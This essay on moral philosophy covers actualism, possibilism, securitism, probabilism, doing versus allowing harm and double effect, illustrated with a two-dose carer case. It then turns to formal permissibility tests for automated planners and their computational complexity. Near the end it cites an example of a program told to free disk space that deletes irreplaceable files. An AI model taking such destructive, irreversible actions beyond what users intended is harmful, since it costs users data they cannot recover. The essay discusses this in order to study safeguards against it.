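Goldman changed her theory in 1978 because of cases in which an agent does two things at the same moment. Suppose Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She would do best to stay in her lane and not accelerate, but she is going to change lanes illegally without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, it would be better for her to accelerate, because that would disrupt the traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, it would be better for her to stay in her lane. But if she did both, she would hit the back of the truck.

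The mistake is to hold fixed what Jones is freely doing at the moment we are assessing. Goldman's revised theory instead compares complete combinations of simultaneous acts, together with whatever later acts the agent could now secure. In 2011, Douglas Portmore developed this idea into securitism, the view that an agent's future conduct limits her obligations only if no intention she could form now would change it.

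Suppose Procrastinate would agree only because she had decided to harm the student with a false promise. She could instead resolve now to write the review, and if she did, she would write it. Goldman's 1976 theory implies that she ought to decline, because agreeing would lead to the broken promise. According to securitism, she ought to agree and write the review, because her present bad intention does not excuse her. Portmore adds that an agent is obligated to follow a course of action only if she can secure it without attitudes she ought not to have. Suppose Doug can ensure at 2 pm that he eats a healthy dinner at 6 only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it. He then has no obligation at 2 pm to eat one.

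Vessel objects that securitism makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. A reliable reviewer has to agree to write the review because she can ensure that she will write it, while an unreliable one may decline. Vessel also argues that securitism leaves vice unrecognised in many cases, and that a possibilist variant avoids both problems. Securitists could reply that we can blame the unreliable reviewer for having become unreliable, much as we trace the ambulance driver's fault back to taking the drug. But this reply works only if she had an earlier chance to become more reliable.

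Jacob Ross raises a problem about obligations that change over time. In his example, Satanists are about to kidnap Sally and corrupt her character. Whatever she intends now, she will kill her child in five years, although she can now ensure that she uses a less painful method. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain simply by deciding to. Securitism implies that she is now obligated to kill the child by the less painful method in five years, but that in five years she will be obligated not to kill at all. The first obligation is certain to disappear before she can act on it, even if she does nothing wrong in the meantime. Ross revised securitism to avoid this result, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that his version has the same problem. Possibilism avoids it because it always requires Sally not to kill.

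### Two oughts, or probabilities

Since each view is partly plausible, some philosophers combine them. Michael McKinsey ranks obligations in levels. Suppose Ben can press a button that kills one person, a button that kills two, a button that kills three, or no button, and he presses the one that kills three. On this view, he violates a primary obligation to press nothing, a secondary obligation to cause only one death, and a tertiary obligation to cause only two. If he had pressed nothing, he would have had no lower-level obligations.

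Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, defend two hybrid views, each with two kinds of "ought". On the simpler one, Single Obligation Hybridism, Procrastinate has a moral obligation to agree, as possibilists think, but in practice she ought to decline, because that is the best course now under her control. By declining she does something wrong in order to avoid doing something worse, which fits our mixed reactions to the case. But if her moral obligation shouldn't guide her decision, it is less clear why we should call it an obligation. The most natural answer is that it gives us a standard for criticising her.

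The same two philosophers later proposed a view with only one kind of "ought". Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, use an example very like the two-dose case. Stella can give Bob two shots, which together would cure him, but the first alone would harm him and she would freely withhold the second. The cure is worth 10, the first shot alone −10, and no treatment 0. They then change the values:

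| | Both shots | No shots | First shot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first shot alone would kill Bob | 10 | 0 | −10,000 |
| It would kill him, but so would the untreated illness | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 |

It seems that Stella shouldn't start when Bob would otherwise survive, but should start when he would otherwise die. Possibilism requires her to start in both cases, and actualism requires her not to start in either.

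Cohen and Timmerman think both views go wrong by assuming that there are facts about what people would freely do. Suppose it is already true that Stella will freely give the first shot tomorrow. Nobody can change what is already true, so whether she gives it isn't up to her, and she won't give it freely. They conclude that there are no truths about future free acts, only probabilities, and that an agent ought to take the immediate act with the highest expected value. If Stella has a 10 per cent chance of giving the second shot after the first, starting has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999. This is worse than 0 but better than −9,999, so the theory gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

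The same calculation shows how reliable Stella has to be. If Bob would otherwise survive, she should start only if she is more than about 99.9 per cent likely to finish. If he would otherwise die, a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough. In the two-dose case, the threshold is one half.

The argument that the future is open is controversial. One can reply that what is true today about Stella's choice depends on what she chooses tomorrow, so the choice is still up to her. But the rule about expected value doesn't need that argument, since we could use the probabilities that the evidence supports. A more serious worry is that probabilism still excuses unreliable people. Cohen and Timmerman answer that an agent who is certain to stop can't freely finish, and so has no obligation to finish. Their answer doesn't cover a carer who has a 40 per cent chance of finishing. This carer is able to cure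 the patient but, under probabilism, has no obligation to begin, while a carer with a 60 per cent chance does.

### What the carer ought to do

The original carer would stop after one dose whatever they now intended. A half-hearted carer would also stop, because they won't resolve at the start to finish the treatment. If they did resolve to, they would finish it. The table shows what each carer ought to do before treatment begins.

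| View | Original carer | Half-hearted carer |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Give the first dose | Give the first dose |
| Goldman's 1976 actualism | Give nothing | Give nothing |
| Securitism | Give nothing | Resolve to finish, and give the first dose |
| Single Obligation Hybridism | Morally, give the first dose; in practice, give nothing | Resolve to finish, and give the first dose |

Once the patient has had the first dose, every view in the table requires the carer to give the second. The views would also agree before the first dose if the carer could arrange for a dependable colleague to finish the treatment, since the carer could then ensure the cure. The dispute therefore matters most when agents know they are unreliable and can't bind themselves to finish the task or hand it over.

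### The best the agent could have done

The gap of 8 in the two-dose case compares the outcome with the best the carer could have achieved, a well-being of 10. This assumes that "could" refers to stepwise ability. If it refers to what the carer could ensure at the start, the best result was 6 and the gap is 4, the same as in the comparison with doing nothing. The Maximizing Account of harm already leaves out results that an agent can't bring about at will, such as hitting the thin ring on the dartboard. The question is whether it should sometimes also leave out results that depend on the agent's own future choices.

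| Point in the story | Best result by stepwise ability | Best result the carer can now ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | 10 | 6 |
| After the first dose | 10 | 10 |
| After the carer stops | 2 | 2 |

If we measure harm by the fall in the best result the carer can ensure, the first dose benefits the patient by 4, because the carer can then ensure the cure. Stopping after that dose harms the patient by 8, leaving a net loss of 4. On the stepwise measure, no step counts as a benefit.

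But a baseline set by what the agent can ensure depends on the agent's character. Without treatment, the patient ends at 6 whoever the carer is. A reliable carer could have ensured a result 4 higher, but the original carer could not have ensured anything better, so in that case there is no shortfall. This is Vessel's objection again, and it is more damaging here, because how much harm a patient suffers shouldn't depend on how dependable the carer is. A baseline of stepwise ability gives both patients the same shortfall of 4, so it is the better measure of what the patient lost through the carer's choices. It is a poor guide for the original carer, though, because that carer would double the shortfall by trying to remove it.

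## Doing harm, allowing it and failing to undo it

With each baseline considered so far, we judge the carer by how well the patient ends up compared with some alternative. Many philosophers think that permissibility also depends on how the agent brings the outcome about. In the standard example, Transplant, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person for the organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that a theory on which only consequences matter seems to permit such acts if others gain more than the victim loses. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome. They often appeal to the difference between doing harm and allowing it, or between intending harm and merely foreseeing it.

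### Doing and allowing

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, other things being equal. Suppose you push a boulder and it crushes someone, or the boulder is already rolling towards them and you could stop it but don't. In both cases, the victim would have lived if you had behaved differently. But you may leave one person in the boulder's path to save five others elsewhere, whereas you may not push it over one person to save five.

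Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's relation to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out her four categories. Agents do harm if they start a harmful sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they remove a barrier to the sequence or fail to stop it. This differs from the distinction between acting and not acting, since an actor who stays at home generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Foot thought doing harm was harder to justify because our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to other people's help.

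Warren Quinn tried to explain why those rights are stronger. If others could rightly injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why interference should be the protected category, since we could also give people some say over their bodies by giving priority to rights over the upper half. Fiona Woollard answers that a body is really ours only if we are protected both from harmful intrusions and from demands to use it for others. We get the first protection if other people may not do us harm, and the second if we may sometimes allow harm to them.

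Jonathan Bennett argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm loses its moral importance once we analyse it. He calls you "positively relevant" to an outcome if most of the ways you could have behaved would not have led to it. Pouring salt on a slug makes you positively relevant to its death, because the slug would have survived most of the other things you could have done. Failing to move it out of the path of a car does not, because most of the alternatives would also have left it there. But the number of ways to avoid a death seems irrelevant to whether causing it was wrong. Bennett thinks killing seems worse only because it is usually easier to avoid.

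Quinn replies with a case in which any movement by Henry will set off an explosion and kill Bill. If Henry waves an arm, he kills Bill, but Bennett has to class this with allowing, because most of Henry's possible movements would have had the same result. In Howard-Snyder's counterexample, which involves preemption, an assassin shoots a man while a second assassin waits to shoot him if the first hesitates. Most of the first assassin's other options would also have ended in the man's death, so Bennett's analysis again wrongly classes a killing with allowing.

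These cases suggest that Bennett has shown only that his own version of the distinction is trivial. Defenders of the doctrine still need an analysis that fits our judgments and also matters morally. Shelly Kagan shows how easily simple proposals fail. One proposal is that you merely allow a harm if and only if it would have happened had you never existed. But suppose a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who starves. The king merely allows this death, even though his brother would have inherited the throne and lived if the king had never existed.

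The doctrine concerns permissibility, not blame. James Rachels compares Smith, who drowns his young cousin, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds his cousin unconscious in the bath and lets him drown. They seem equally bad, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replies that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing even if killing needs a stronger justification. Similarly, the police need less justification than other citizens to enter your home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else.

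### Double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that an agent intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than equal harm that the agent merely foresees. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect provided that the act is not wrong in itself, the agent aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad.

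Foot discussed two cases that seem to support this. A judge can frame and kill an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Foot thought it would be wrong for the judge to kill the one, but not for the driver. The judge's plan works only if the innocent man dies, whereas the driver's plan would work just as well if the man on the track escaped.

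But Foot preferred to explain the cases by the difference between doing and allowing. The judge has to choose between killing one person and letting five die, but the driver will kill someone either way. Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander, who would be letting the five die, rather than killing them, if he did nothing. It still seems permissible to turn the trolley, and double effect can explain why, although Thomson later came to think that turning it was wrong. Frances Kamm points out that the difference between doing and allowing still matters here, because the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone if there were five people on each track.

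Scanlon, like Thomson, objects to explaining permissibility by an agent's aims, as double effect does. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory next to a children's hospital. It would be strange to answer that it depends on his aim. He wants to know whether the military gain justifies the deaths, and his aim changes neither the gain nor the deaths. Scanlon thinks intentions seem relevant because we also use moral principles to criticise how people reach their decisions.

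A defender of double effect can reply that the doctrine is about what the pilot plans to do, not a passing state of mind. A pilot who wants to destroy the factory will go home once it is gone, but one who wants to kill the children will come back if they survive. Intentions therefore matter when they guide later steps, and formal versions of the doctrine also apply it to plans. The reply is much weaker when an agent performs one irreversible act with no later steps.

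The doctrine of double effect can permit a carer to keep the second dose for someone else whose need is important enough, because the carer foresees that the patient will remain injured but doesn't intend it. A carer who withheld the dose to study the injury would be using the patient's suffering as a means. Both judgments hold whether or not the carer caused the injury.

### The poisoned teapot

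The doctrine of doing and allowing also faces a difficulty about the agent's own past. In *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015), Jason Hanna asks what an agent owes to someone whose life is in danger because of something the agent did earlier. (He is not Nathan Hanna, who defends the counterfactual account of harm.) Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* (*Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, 2021) discusses a version of the problem in which an agent has put poison in a teapot, and someone will drink from it and die unless the agent warns them.

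If the agent stays silent, the poisoning will turn out to have been a killing, though the silence is not a second act of killing. Philosophers call staying silent in such a case "letting oneself do harm", and two variations on the story make it hard to classify. In one, the agent can either warn the victim or save two strangers from drowning. In the other, two people are going to drink the tea, and the agent can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road.

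| How we classify staying silent | Warn one victim, or save two strangers? | Run over one person to save two victims? |
|---|---|---|
| As doing harm | Warn the victim | Yes |
| As merely allowing harm | Save the strangers | No |
| Intuitive verdict | Warn the victim | No |

Neither classification matches both intuitions. Ingmar Persson uses "self-other divide" for the idea that the harms we cause have special importance, and "present-self focus" for the idea that our present acts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Jason Hanna argues that explanations of one intuition tend to conflict with the other.

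Persson (2002), in *Två handling/underlåtelseparadoxer* ("two act-omission paradoxes"), describes a case even closer to the carer's. You give Vic a light push to get past him on a narrow ledge, and he loses his balance. He will fall to his death unless you help him, but if he falls, his body will stop a landslide that is about to kill five people. On the deontological view Persson criticises, you may not push Vic to his death to save the five, but you may let him be killed to save them. Here, though, letting him be killed means letting yourself kill him. If it is wrong to kill him, it also seems wrong to let yourself kill him. The same conduct then appears both permissible and wrong.

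Persson thinks it would be wrong to push Vic lightly and then not help him, because only the two together make a killing. He doesn't think the push was wrong by itself. Someone might object that the push is in the past and only the consequences from now on matter. Persson replies that a past promise to prevent something could still make it wrong to let that thing happen.

In a review of the 2013 book in which Persson developed these arguments, Woollard thinks the charge of contradiction is hasty. Most defenders claim only that *merely* allowing harm is easier to justify. Jeff McMahan, for example, counts a death as a letting die only if the agent didn't cause the victim's need for help. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why the agent's past should matter. Persson anticipates the reply and argues that neither the self-other divide nor the present-self focus is well justified.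 He finds it mysterious that the present should be special, and sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about our own violations of rights than about other people's.

### Why an agent's own past might matter

One solution is to treat the poisoning and the silence as a single act of doing harm, extended over time. This explains why the agent should warn the victim before saving the strangers. To explain why she may not run over the person on the road, we could add that people control their present choices more directly than their past or future ones.

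But that addition doesn't help when both harms began in the past. In another of Jason Hanna's cases, an agent did something last week that was about to kill five people. She has just pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else, and a second button would undo the effects of the first. Hanna presumes deontologists would require her to press the second button, since pressing the first was wrong. Unruh points out that this would put the five back in danger, which may also be wrong.

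Hanna suggests that our intuitions favour stopping whichever harmful act is closest to the present. Unruh thinks the order of the acts matters instead. Suppose neither act has happened yet, but the agent knows she will endanger the five and then press the first button. It seems permissible for her to disable that button now, even though the act that endangers the five is closer to the present.

To solve this problem, Unruh classifies letting oneself do harm as a kind of allowing, with an extra moral reason against it. On this view, people who wrongly put others at risk acquire special obligations to them. These obligations require the poisoner to warn her victim before helping strangers, but they don't permit her to kill someone on the way to warn the victim. Unruh rejects a third category between doing and allowing, called "dallowing", partly because it leaves open how much harder dallowing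 is to justify than allowing.

This seems the best answer to the charge of self-indulgence, because the agent is concerned with what she owes her victim rather than with her own moral purity. Persson accepts that we may give special weight to our own promises, but argues that killing is different, because only the person who made a promise can break it, while Vic's death is a killing whoever pushed him. However, a duty to undo a harm is like a promise in this respect, because if someone else pushed Vic, that person owes him the rescue and you have only the ordinary duty to help. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, similarly defends the prohibition on violating rights by appealing to the agent's relation to her would-be victims.

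Woollard adds an explanation based on what morality can demand of us. We may usually allow harm because others have no general claim to the use of our bodies. But if our own body or past behaviour is part of the threat, having to protect the victim doesn't seem to put us at their service in the same way. So we must make greater sacrifices for someone we have endangered than for someone in danger for other reasons.

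Special obligations are harder to apply to harms that an agent has not yet started. Jason Hanna imagines a man who will become violent in his sleep unless he buys an expensive drug. Donating the money would prevent more harm, but it seems he should buy the drug, even though he hasn't wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. Someone prone to drunk driving ought to book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could save a life elsewhere. This means planning around one's own expected failures, as actualists recommend. But there are limits to what such planning can justify. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* rejects the view that an agent may violate moral constraints to reduce her own total violations, for example by killing one person to prevent herself from killing five.

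It is also unclear whether the agent must have been at fault. *Reparative Justice* (2018) argues that duties of repair require somewhat faulty behaviour, but less blameworthiness than punishment does, because their purpose is to shift the burden of a wrongful harm away from the victim. Unruh holds that even a blameless poisoner should put her victims first. If one of the victims had mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the poisoner should still go back to warn them once she found out. On this view, the carer with the mislabelled bottle would have a special duty to give the second dose as soon as the mistake was discovered, despite having an excellent excuse for the injury.

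Unruh argues that cases like these are common when harm takes a long time to develop. A government that funded coal-fired power stations may have many chances over the next fifty years to limit the damage. If it doesn't take them, it lets itself do harm, even if different people are in office by then. A campaign group that never supported the power stations but fails to press for action merely allows the harm.

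### The second dose

Withholding the second dose is an omission that leaves the patient with a loss of 8. The first dose lowered the patient's outcome from 6 to 2, so 4 units of the loss are an injury that the carer caused and could still undo. The other 4 come from not curing an illness that the carer did not cause. Describing the whole loss as a failure to help would therefore be misleading.

Suppose an antidote would reverse the injury without treating the illness, leaving the patient at 6. The antidote is simply a benefit if we restart the inaction baseline after the first dose, but if we take that dose into account, it only undoes the injury the carer caused.

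| Carer's second step | Final well-being | Compared with doing nothing from now on | Keeping the first dose in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 2 | 0 | Injury of 4 remains, cure worth 4 not given |
| Give the antidote | 6 | +4 | Injury undone, cure worth 4 not given |
| Give the second dose | 10 | +8 | Injury undone, cure worth 4 given |

The restarted comparison counts the injury at the first step, but at the second it implies that the carer has no more reason to give the dose than the visitor to the ward, who could also have given it. Either would provide a benefit of 8 by giving it, and neither would do harm by not giving it.

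Some versions of the doctrine of doing and allowing have the same weakness. *The Morality of Interference* discusses the idea that doing harm means interfering with events that would not otherwise have led to it. Before treatment, events were leading to 6, so giving only the first dose was an interference. After that dose they are leading to 2, so a carer who stands by doesn't interfere with them.

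Woollard's account might avoid this, because she allows some negative facts to be part of a harmful sequence if they go against what we normally presuppose. We normally presuppose that a carer who has started a two-dose treatment will finish it, so withholding the second dose could count as doing harm. But this depends heavily on what we take to be normal, and the review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* argues that her account can't accommodate some clear cases of doing harm, partly because it uses normal presuppositions.

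*Teleology, Consequentialism, and the Past* argues that a theory can require the best outcome and still make permissibility depend on earlier promises and wrongs. Such a theory could count an injury left in place by the person who caused it as worse than an equal injury from illness. A theory that compares outcomes therefore doesn't have to restart the comparison at each step, and doing so is a choice about how to apply it.

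The verdicts differ when someone else needs the remaining dose. Suppose the patient who had the first dose would gain 8 from it, and another of the carer's patients, who has had no treatment, would gain 9. If only future gains count, the carer should give it to the untreated patient. On Unruh's view, the carer has a special obligation to the first patient, and an extra gain of 1 seems too small to outweigh it. The need to save the untreated patient's life could be enough to outweigh it.

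Unruh's view leaves open exactly where the balance shifts. Some intuitions suggest that the special obligation is very strong. Unruh thinks a poisoner who is only 75 per cent sure she used arsenic rather than sugar may go back to pour away the tea, even if she could instead save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. The objection to "dallowing", that it leaves the strength of the reason unspecified, seems to apply here too.

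A duty to undo one's own harm is also different from a duty to finish what one has started. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone pushing a suitcase with a person inside. Pushing it for the full hour will kill that person, but at the start, when nobody knows who is inside, pushing is better for everyone in expectation. After half an hour the agent can see who it is, and the version of deontology under discussion then requires the agent to stop. The person is left mildly traumatised and worse off than if the pushing had never begun. The post treats this predictable change of course as an objection to that version. The agent can limit the harm only by stopping, unlike the carer, who has to continue in order to undo it.

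## Rules for judging a whole plan, and what it takes to check them

If a rule lets someone start pushing the suitcase and then requires them to stop, one remedy is to judge the whole hour at once. We then have to specify which other courses of action to compare it with. Lindner and colleagues wrote out several rules for judging whole plans, intended for automated planning systems, programs that search for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. *Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2018 workshop paper on these rules, a 2019 conference version and an extended 2020 journal version. The rules are defined exactly enough that we can prove how much computation it takes to apply them.

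### The planning model

The model describes a situation using variables, each with a limited range of values. A fact, such as the lever being on the left, assigns a value to one variable, and a state assigns a value to every variable. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which give variables new values. Effects can be conditional. For example, pulling a lever moves it left if it was on the right and right if it was on the left. The model also includes an empty action that changes nothing.

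The world can change without the agent doing anything. An outside event has a precondition and one or more fixed times, and it happens at each of those times if the precondition holds. For example, a runaway trolley moves forward at time 1 and again at time 2, whatever the bystander does.

The modeller gives every fact and every action of the agent a number, which is negative for morally bad, zero for neutral and positive for morally good. The value of a plan's result is the sum of the values of the facts in its final state. Actions have their own values so that the modeller can mark an action as wrong in itself.

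A rule that judges a plan only by its final state does not count a temporary harm unless the modeller adds a fact recording that it happened. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) instead expresses an agent's values in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and compares plans by which values they promote and how many.

To find out what would have happened without an action, we replay the plan with the empty action in its place. If a later step is then impossible because its preconditions no longer hold, we skip it and continue with the next. For instance, if we remove the first dose from the full treatment, the carer can't give the second either, and the patient ends at 6.

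The replay never adds anything the agent would have done instead. When Bobby Knight chokes Phil, we compare the choking with the same events minus the choking, and we leave out the dismemberment Knight would otherwise have turned to. The choking therefore doesn't count as a benefit to Phil just because Knight is violent enough that he would otherwise have done something worse.

### Six tests

Lindner and colleagues define six tests of whether a plan is permissible.

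| Test | A plan passes if and only if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions has a negative value |
| Utilitarian | no state the agent could have reached has a higher total value than its final state |
| Do-no-harm | every bad fact in its final state would still hold whichever of its actions the agent had skipped |
| Asimovian | no other available plan would have avoided any bad fact in its final state |
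| No instrumental harm | no bad fact in its final state is a means to the agent's goal |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and no-instrumental-harm tests, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a positive total value |

The Asimovian test is named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A bad fact counts as a means if the plan reaches its goal but would have failed to reach it if some of the plan's actions had not produced that fact. To check this, we remove only that effect and leave the rest of each action unchanged.

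Lindner and colleagues try the tests on two trolley problems. In the classic version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The survival of the five is worth 5 and their deaths −5, while the survival of the one person is worth 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever is neutral in itself, but pushing someone has a value of −1.

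| Test | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Pass | Fail |
| Utilitarian | Pass | Pass |
| Do-no-harm | Fail | Fail |
| Asimovian | Fail | Fail |
| No instrumental harm | Pass | Fail |
| Double effect | Pass | Fail |

The deontological verdicts restate what the modeller assumed about pulling and pushing. The verdicts on instrumental harm are more informative because they follow from the structure of the two cases. If we delete the man's death from the lever case, the five still survive because the trolley has left their track. If we delete it from the footbridge case, the man stays on the bridge and the trolley hits the five.

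Doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm test, because an empty plan has no actions to skip, but it fails the utilitarian and Asimovian tests in both trolley problems. The Asimovian test forbids every option in these problems, because each option leads to a death that another would have avoided. Acting would have saved the five, and doing nothing would have saved the one. The test applies to each bad fact separately, without counting any new harm that the alternative brings.

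This result requires the alternatives to include courses of action that don't achieve the agent's goal. The one man's death is avoidable because the agent could let the trolley run on, even though that wouldn't save the five. Lindner and colleagues' procedure for checking the Asimovian test therefore drops the original goal when it searches for an alternative.

A natural repair would forbid a plan only if some alternative avoided one of its harms without adding another. Both options in each trolley problem would then be permitted. The agent would always have a permissible option, but the test would no longer help anyone choose between one death and five.

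A plan can pass the do-no-harm test but fail the test for instrumental harm, even though the second seems more tolerant. Lindner and colleagues give an example in which an outside event would cause the harm even if the agent didn't act, so the plan passes the first test. But the agent's action also sets up a condition under which the event achieves the goal only if the harm has already occurred. The harm is therefore a means to the goal, and the plan fails the second test.

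### Why the tests skip some actions and keep others

The do-no-harm test would be much simpler if we removed only one action at a time, or the whole plan at once. Removing single actions isn't enough when a plan contains two actions that would each cause the harm alone. The harm still happens if either one is skipped, just as removing one of Hanna's two bullets doesn't save the victim.

Removing the whole plan fails in a different case, where a patient arrives with an injury and a carer heals it and then inflicts it again. The patient would have been just as badly injured if the carer had done nothing. We can detect the carer's harm only by keeping the healing and removing the new injury. Lindner and colleagues therefore require considering every subset of the plan's actions.

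The same reasoning applies to means. If someone presses a light switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change whether the light ends up on or off, but deleting one does. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, we have to delete both effects to show that the light was needed to see an object.

But skipping arbitrary actions can make a plan fail the do-no-harm test over harm that would have happened even if the agent had done nothing. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built a planner around this test and tried it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a grid. In one example, a crate stands on a railway track where a train is due. The player plans to walk past it and push a different crate onto the goal. The train would hit the crate even if the player stood still. If we skip the player's first step, however, the remaining steps happen to push the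 crate off the track. The test therefore counts the crash as avoidable, and the plan fails the test.

Benninger accepts this verdict but worries that a planner may miss it. If the second step is described as "move right from square 2 to square 3" rather than just "move right", the player can't take it once we skip the first. The replay then skips the second step too, so the crate stays on the track and the plan passes. A moral verdict shouldn't depend on how narrowly someone described a step.

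The verdict is also doubtful. Lindner and colleagues intend the do-no-harm test to forbid causing harm but not failing to prevent it. A player who walks past the track has at most failed to prevent a crash, and it seems irrelevant that an altered version of the walk would have prevented it.

### The two doses

We can put the two-dose case into this form by assigning values to the patient's condition. Being alive is worth 6, being uninjured 2 and being injured −2. The illness is worth 0 at first, 2 once cured and −2 once severe. The first dose causes the injury. The second, which is possible only after the first, heals the injury and cures the illness. A timed event later makes any uncured illness severe. These values reproduce the starting level of 8 and the three results of 10, 6 and 2. Suppose that neither dose is bad in itself and that the carer's only goal is for the patient to be alive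 at the end. All three courses then count as plans.

| Test | No dose | First dose only | Both doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Utilitarian | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Do-no-harm | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Asimovian | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No instrumental harm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Double effect | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Under the do-no-harm test, the carer who gives one dose is at fault for the injury, because skipping the dose would have prevented it. The severe illness doesn't count against this carer, because removing actions from the plan could not have prevented it. Under the Asimovian test, the illness counts against both this carer and one who gives nothing.

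The utilitarian and Asimovian tests cover every sequence of actions the agent can carry out, so they are in effect possibilist. Under both tests, giving nothing is impermissible even for a carer who is certain to stop after one dose. This matters less for a planning program that will carry out whatever plan it produces.

Surprisingly, giving only the first dose passes the double-effect test. The final state has a total value of 2, which is positive only because it includes 6 for the patient's being alive, which the carer did nothing to bring about. If being alive were worth 3, the totals for the three courses would be 7, 3 and −1, and the single dose would fail, although the differences between the courses would not change. The doctrine requires weighing the good an act does against its harm, so the last condition should compare the final state with a baseline such as inaction, not with zero.

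The full treatment injures the patient along the way but passes every test because the injury has gone by the end. For the same reason, an interrogator who hurt a prisoner to get a password and then healed the wound could pass the test for instrumental harm. Benninger suggests forbidding temporary avoidable harm, partly to speed up the search for a plan, but this would rule out the cure in the two-dose case.

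### How hard the tests are to apply

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) distinguishes local evaluation, which considers only what the agent chose, from global evaluation, which also compares it with what else the agent could have done. The deontological test is local, and a program can check it by reading the plan once, in time proportional to the plan's length. This is well within polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

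The do-no-harm test is harder because a plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets. We can show that a plan fails by naming one bad fact and one set of actions to skip, which anyone can confirm by replaying the plan, but showing that it passes may require ruling out every subset. The class co-NP consists of problems whose negative answers have short proofs of this kind. Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it.

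The proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a plan. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether some assignment of values to true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three conditions on the variables. The plan begins with one action for each variable, which switches it from false to true. Choosing which of these actions to skip amounts to choosing an assignment. Later actions check the clauses. If all the clauses hold, the next action averts a harm, but the final action brings it back. By skipping the final action as well, we can avoid the harm if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for the do-no-harm test would therefore give a fast method for 3SAT.

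The tests for instrumental harm and double effect are also co-NP-complete. Both involve deleting subsets of effects instead of subsets of actions. The other conditions of double effect are quick to check.

The utilitarian and Asimovian tests compare a plan with every available plan, not just with cut-down versions of itself. An alternative may be exponentially longer than the plan we are judging, so there may be no short proof even that a plan fails. Both tests are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of co-NP.

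Under the Asimovian test, deciding whether an agent may do nothing can be as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. Any planning problem with a single goal fact that is false at the start can be turned into such a decision by counting the fact's being false as bad and everything else as neutral. Doing nothing then fails the test if and only if some plan reaches the goal. Under the do-no-harm test, doing nothing needs no checking.

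These results describe the worst case, and Benninger's experiments show that it arises when a harm occurs for which the agent is not responsible. In one Sokoban puzzle, the shortest ordinary solution runs over a cat, and a permissible one takes 22 steps. A version of the planner that tested only finished plans solved the puzzle in under a second. When Benninger added a train crash that the player couldn't prevent, the same method took about 14 minutes. Without the crash, the final state of the permissible plan contained nothing bad, so there was nothing to check. With it, the planner had to replay all 4,194,304 versions of the plan to confirm that none avoided the crash.

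*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), a survey of complexity results, concludes that moral competence depends closely on resources such as time, memory and knowledge. An agent with limited resources has to settle for a feasible answer instead of the best one.

### Harm already present at the start

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, avoid most of this work by comparing later states only with the initial one. In one of their examples, a program told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" condition that holds at the start must still hold after every step, even if the agent then has to refuse an order. A "restore" condition need only hold again at the end, and the user's goal takes priority over it.

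Both constraints excuse harm that is already present. If the agent is told to keep certain files private and one is readable at the start, the agent needn't protect that file. This also means dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint, which takes only polynomial time. If an effect conflicts with a constraint, the planner can disregard the effect if it was already true at the start, keep it from being triggered if it is conditional, make it harmless (for example, by backing up a file before deleting it), or reject the action. The search can still be long, since rejecting actions may force the planner to look much further for a safe plan.

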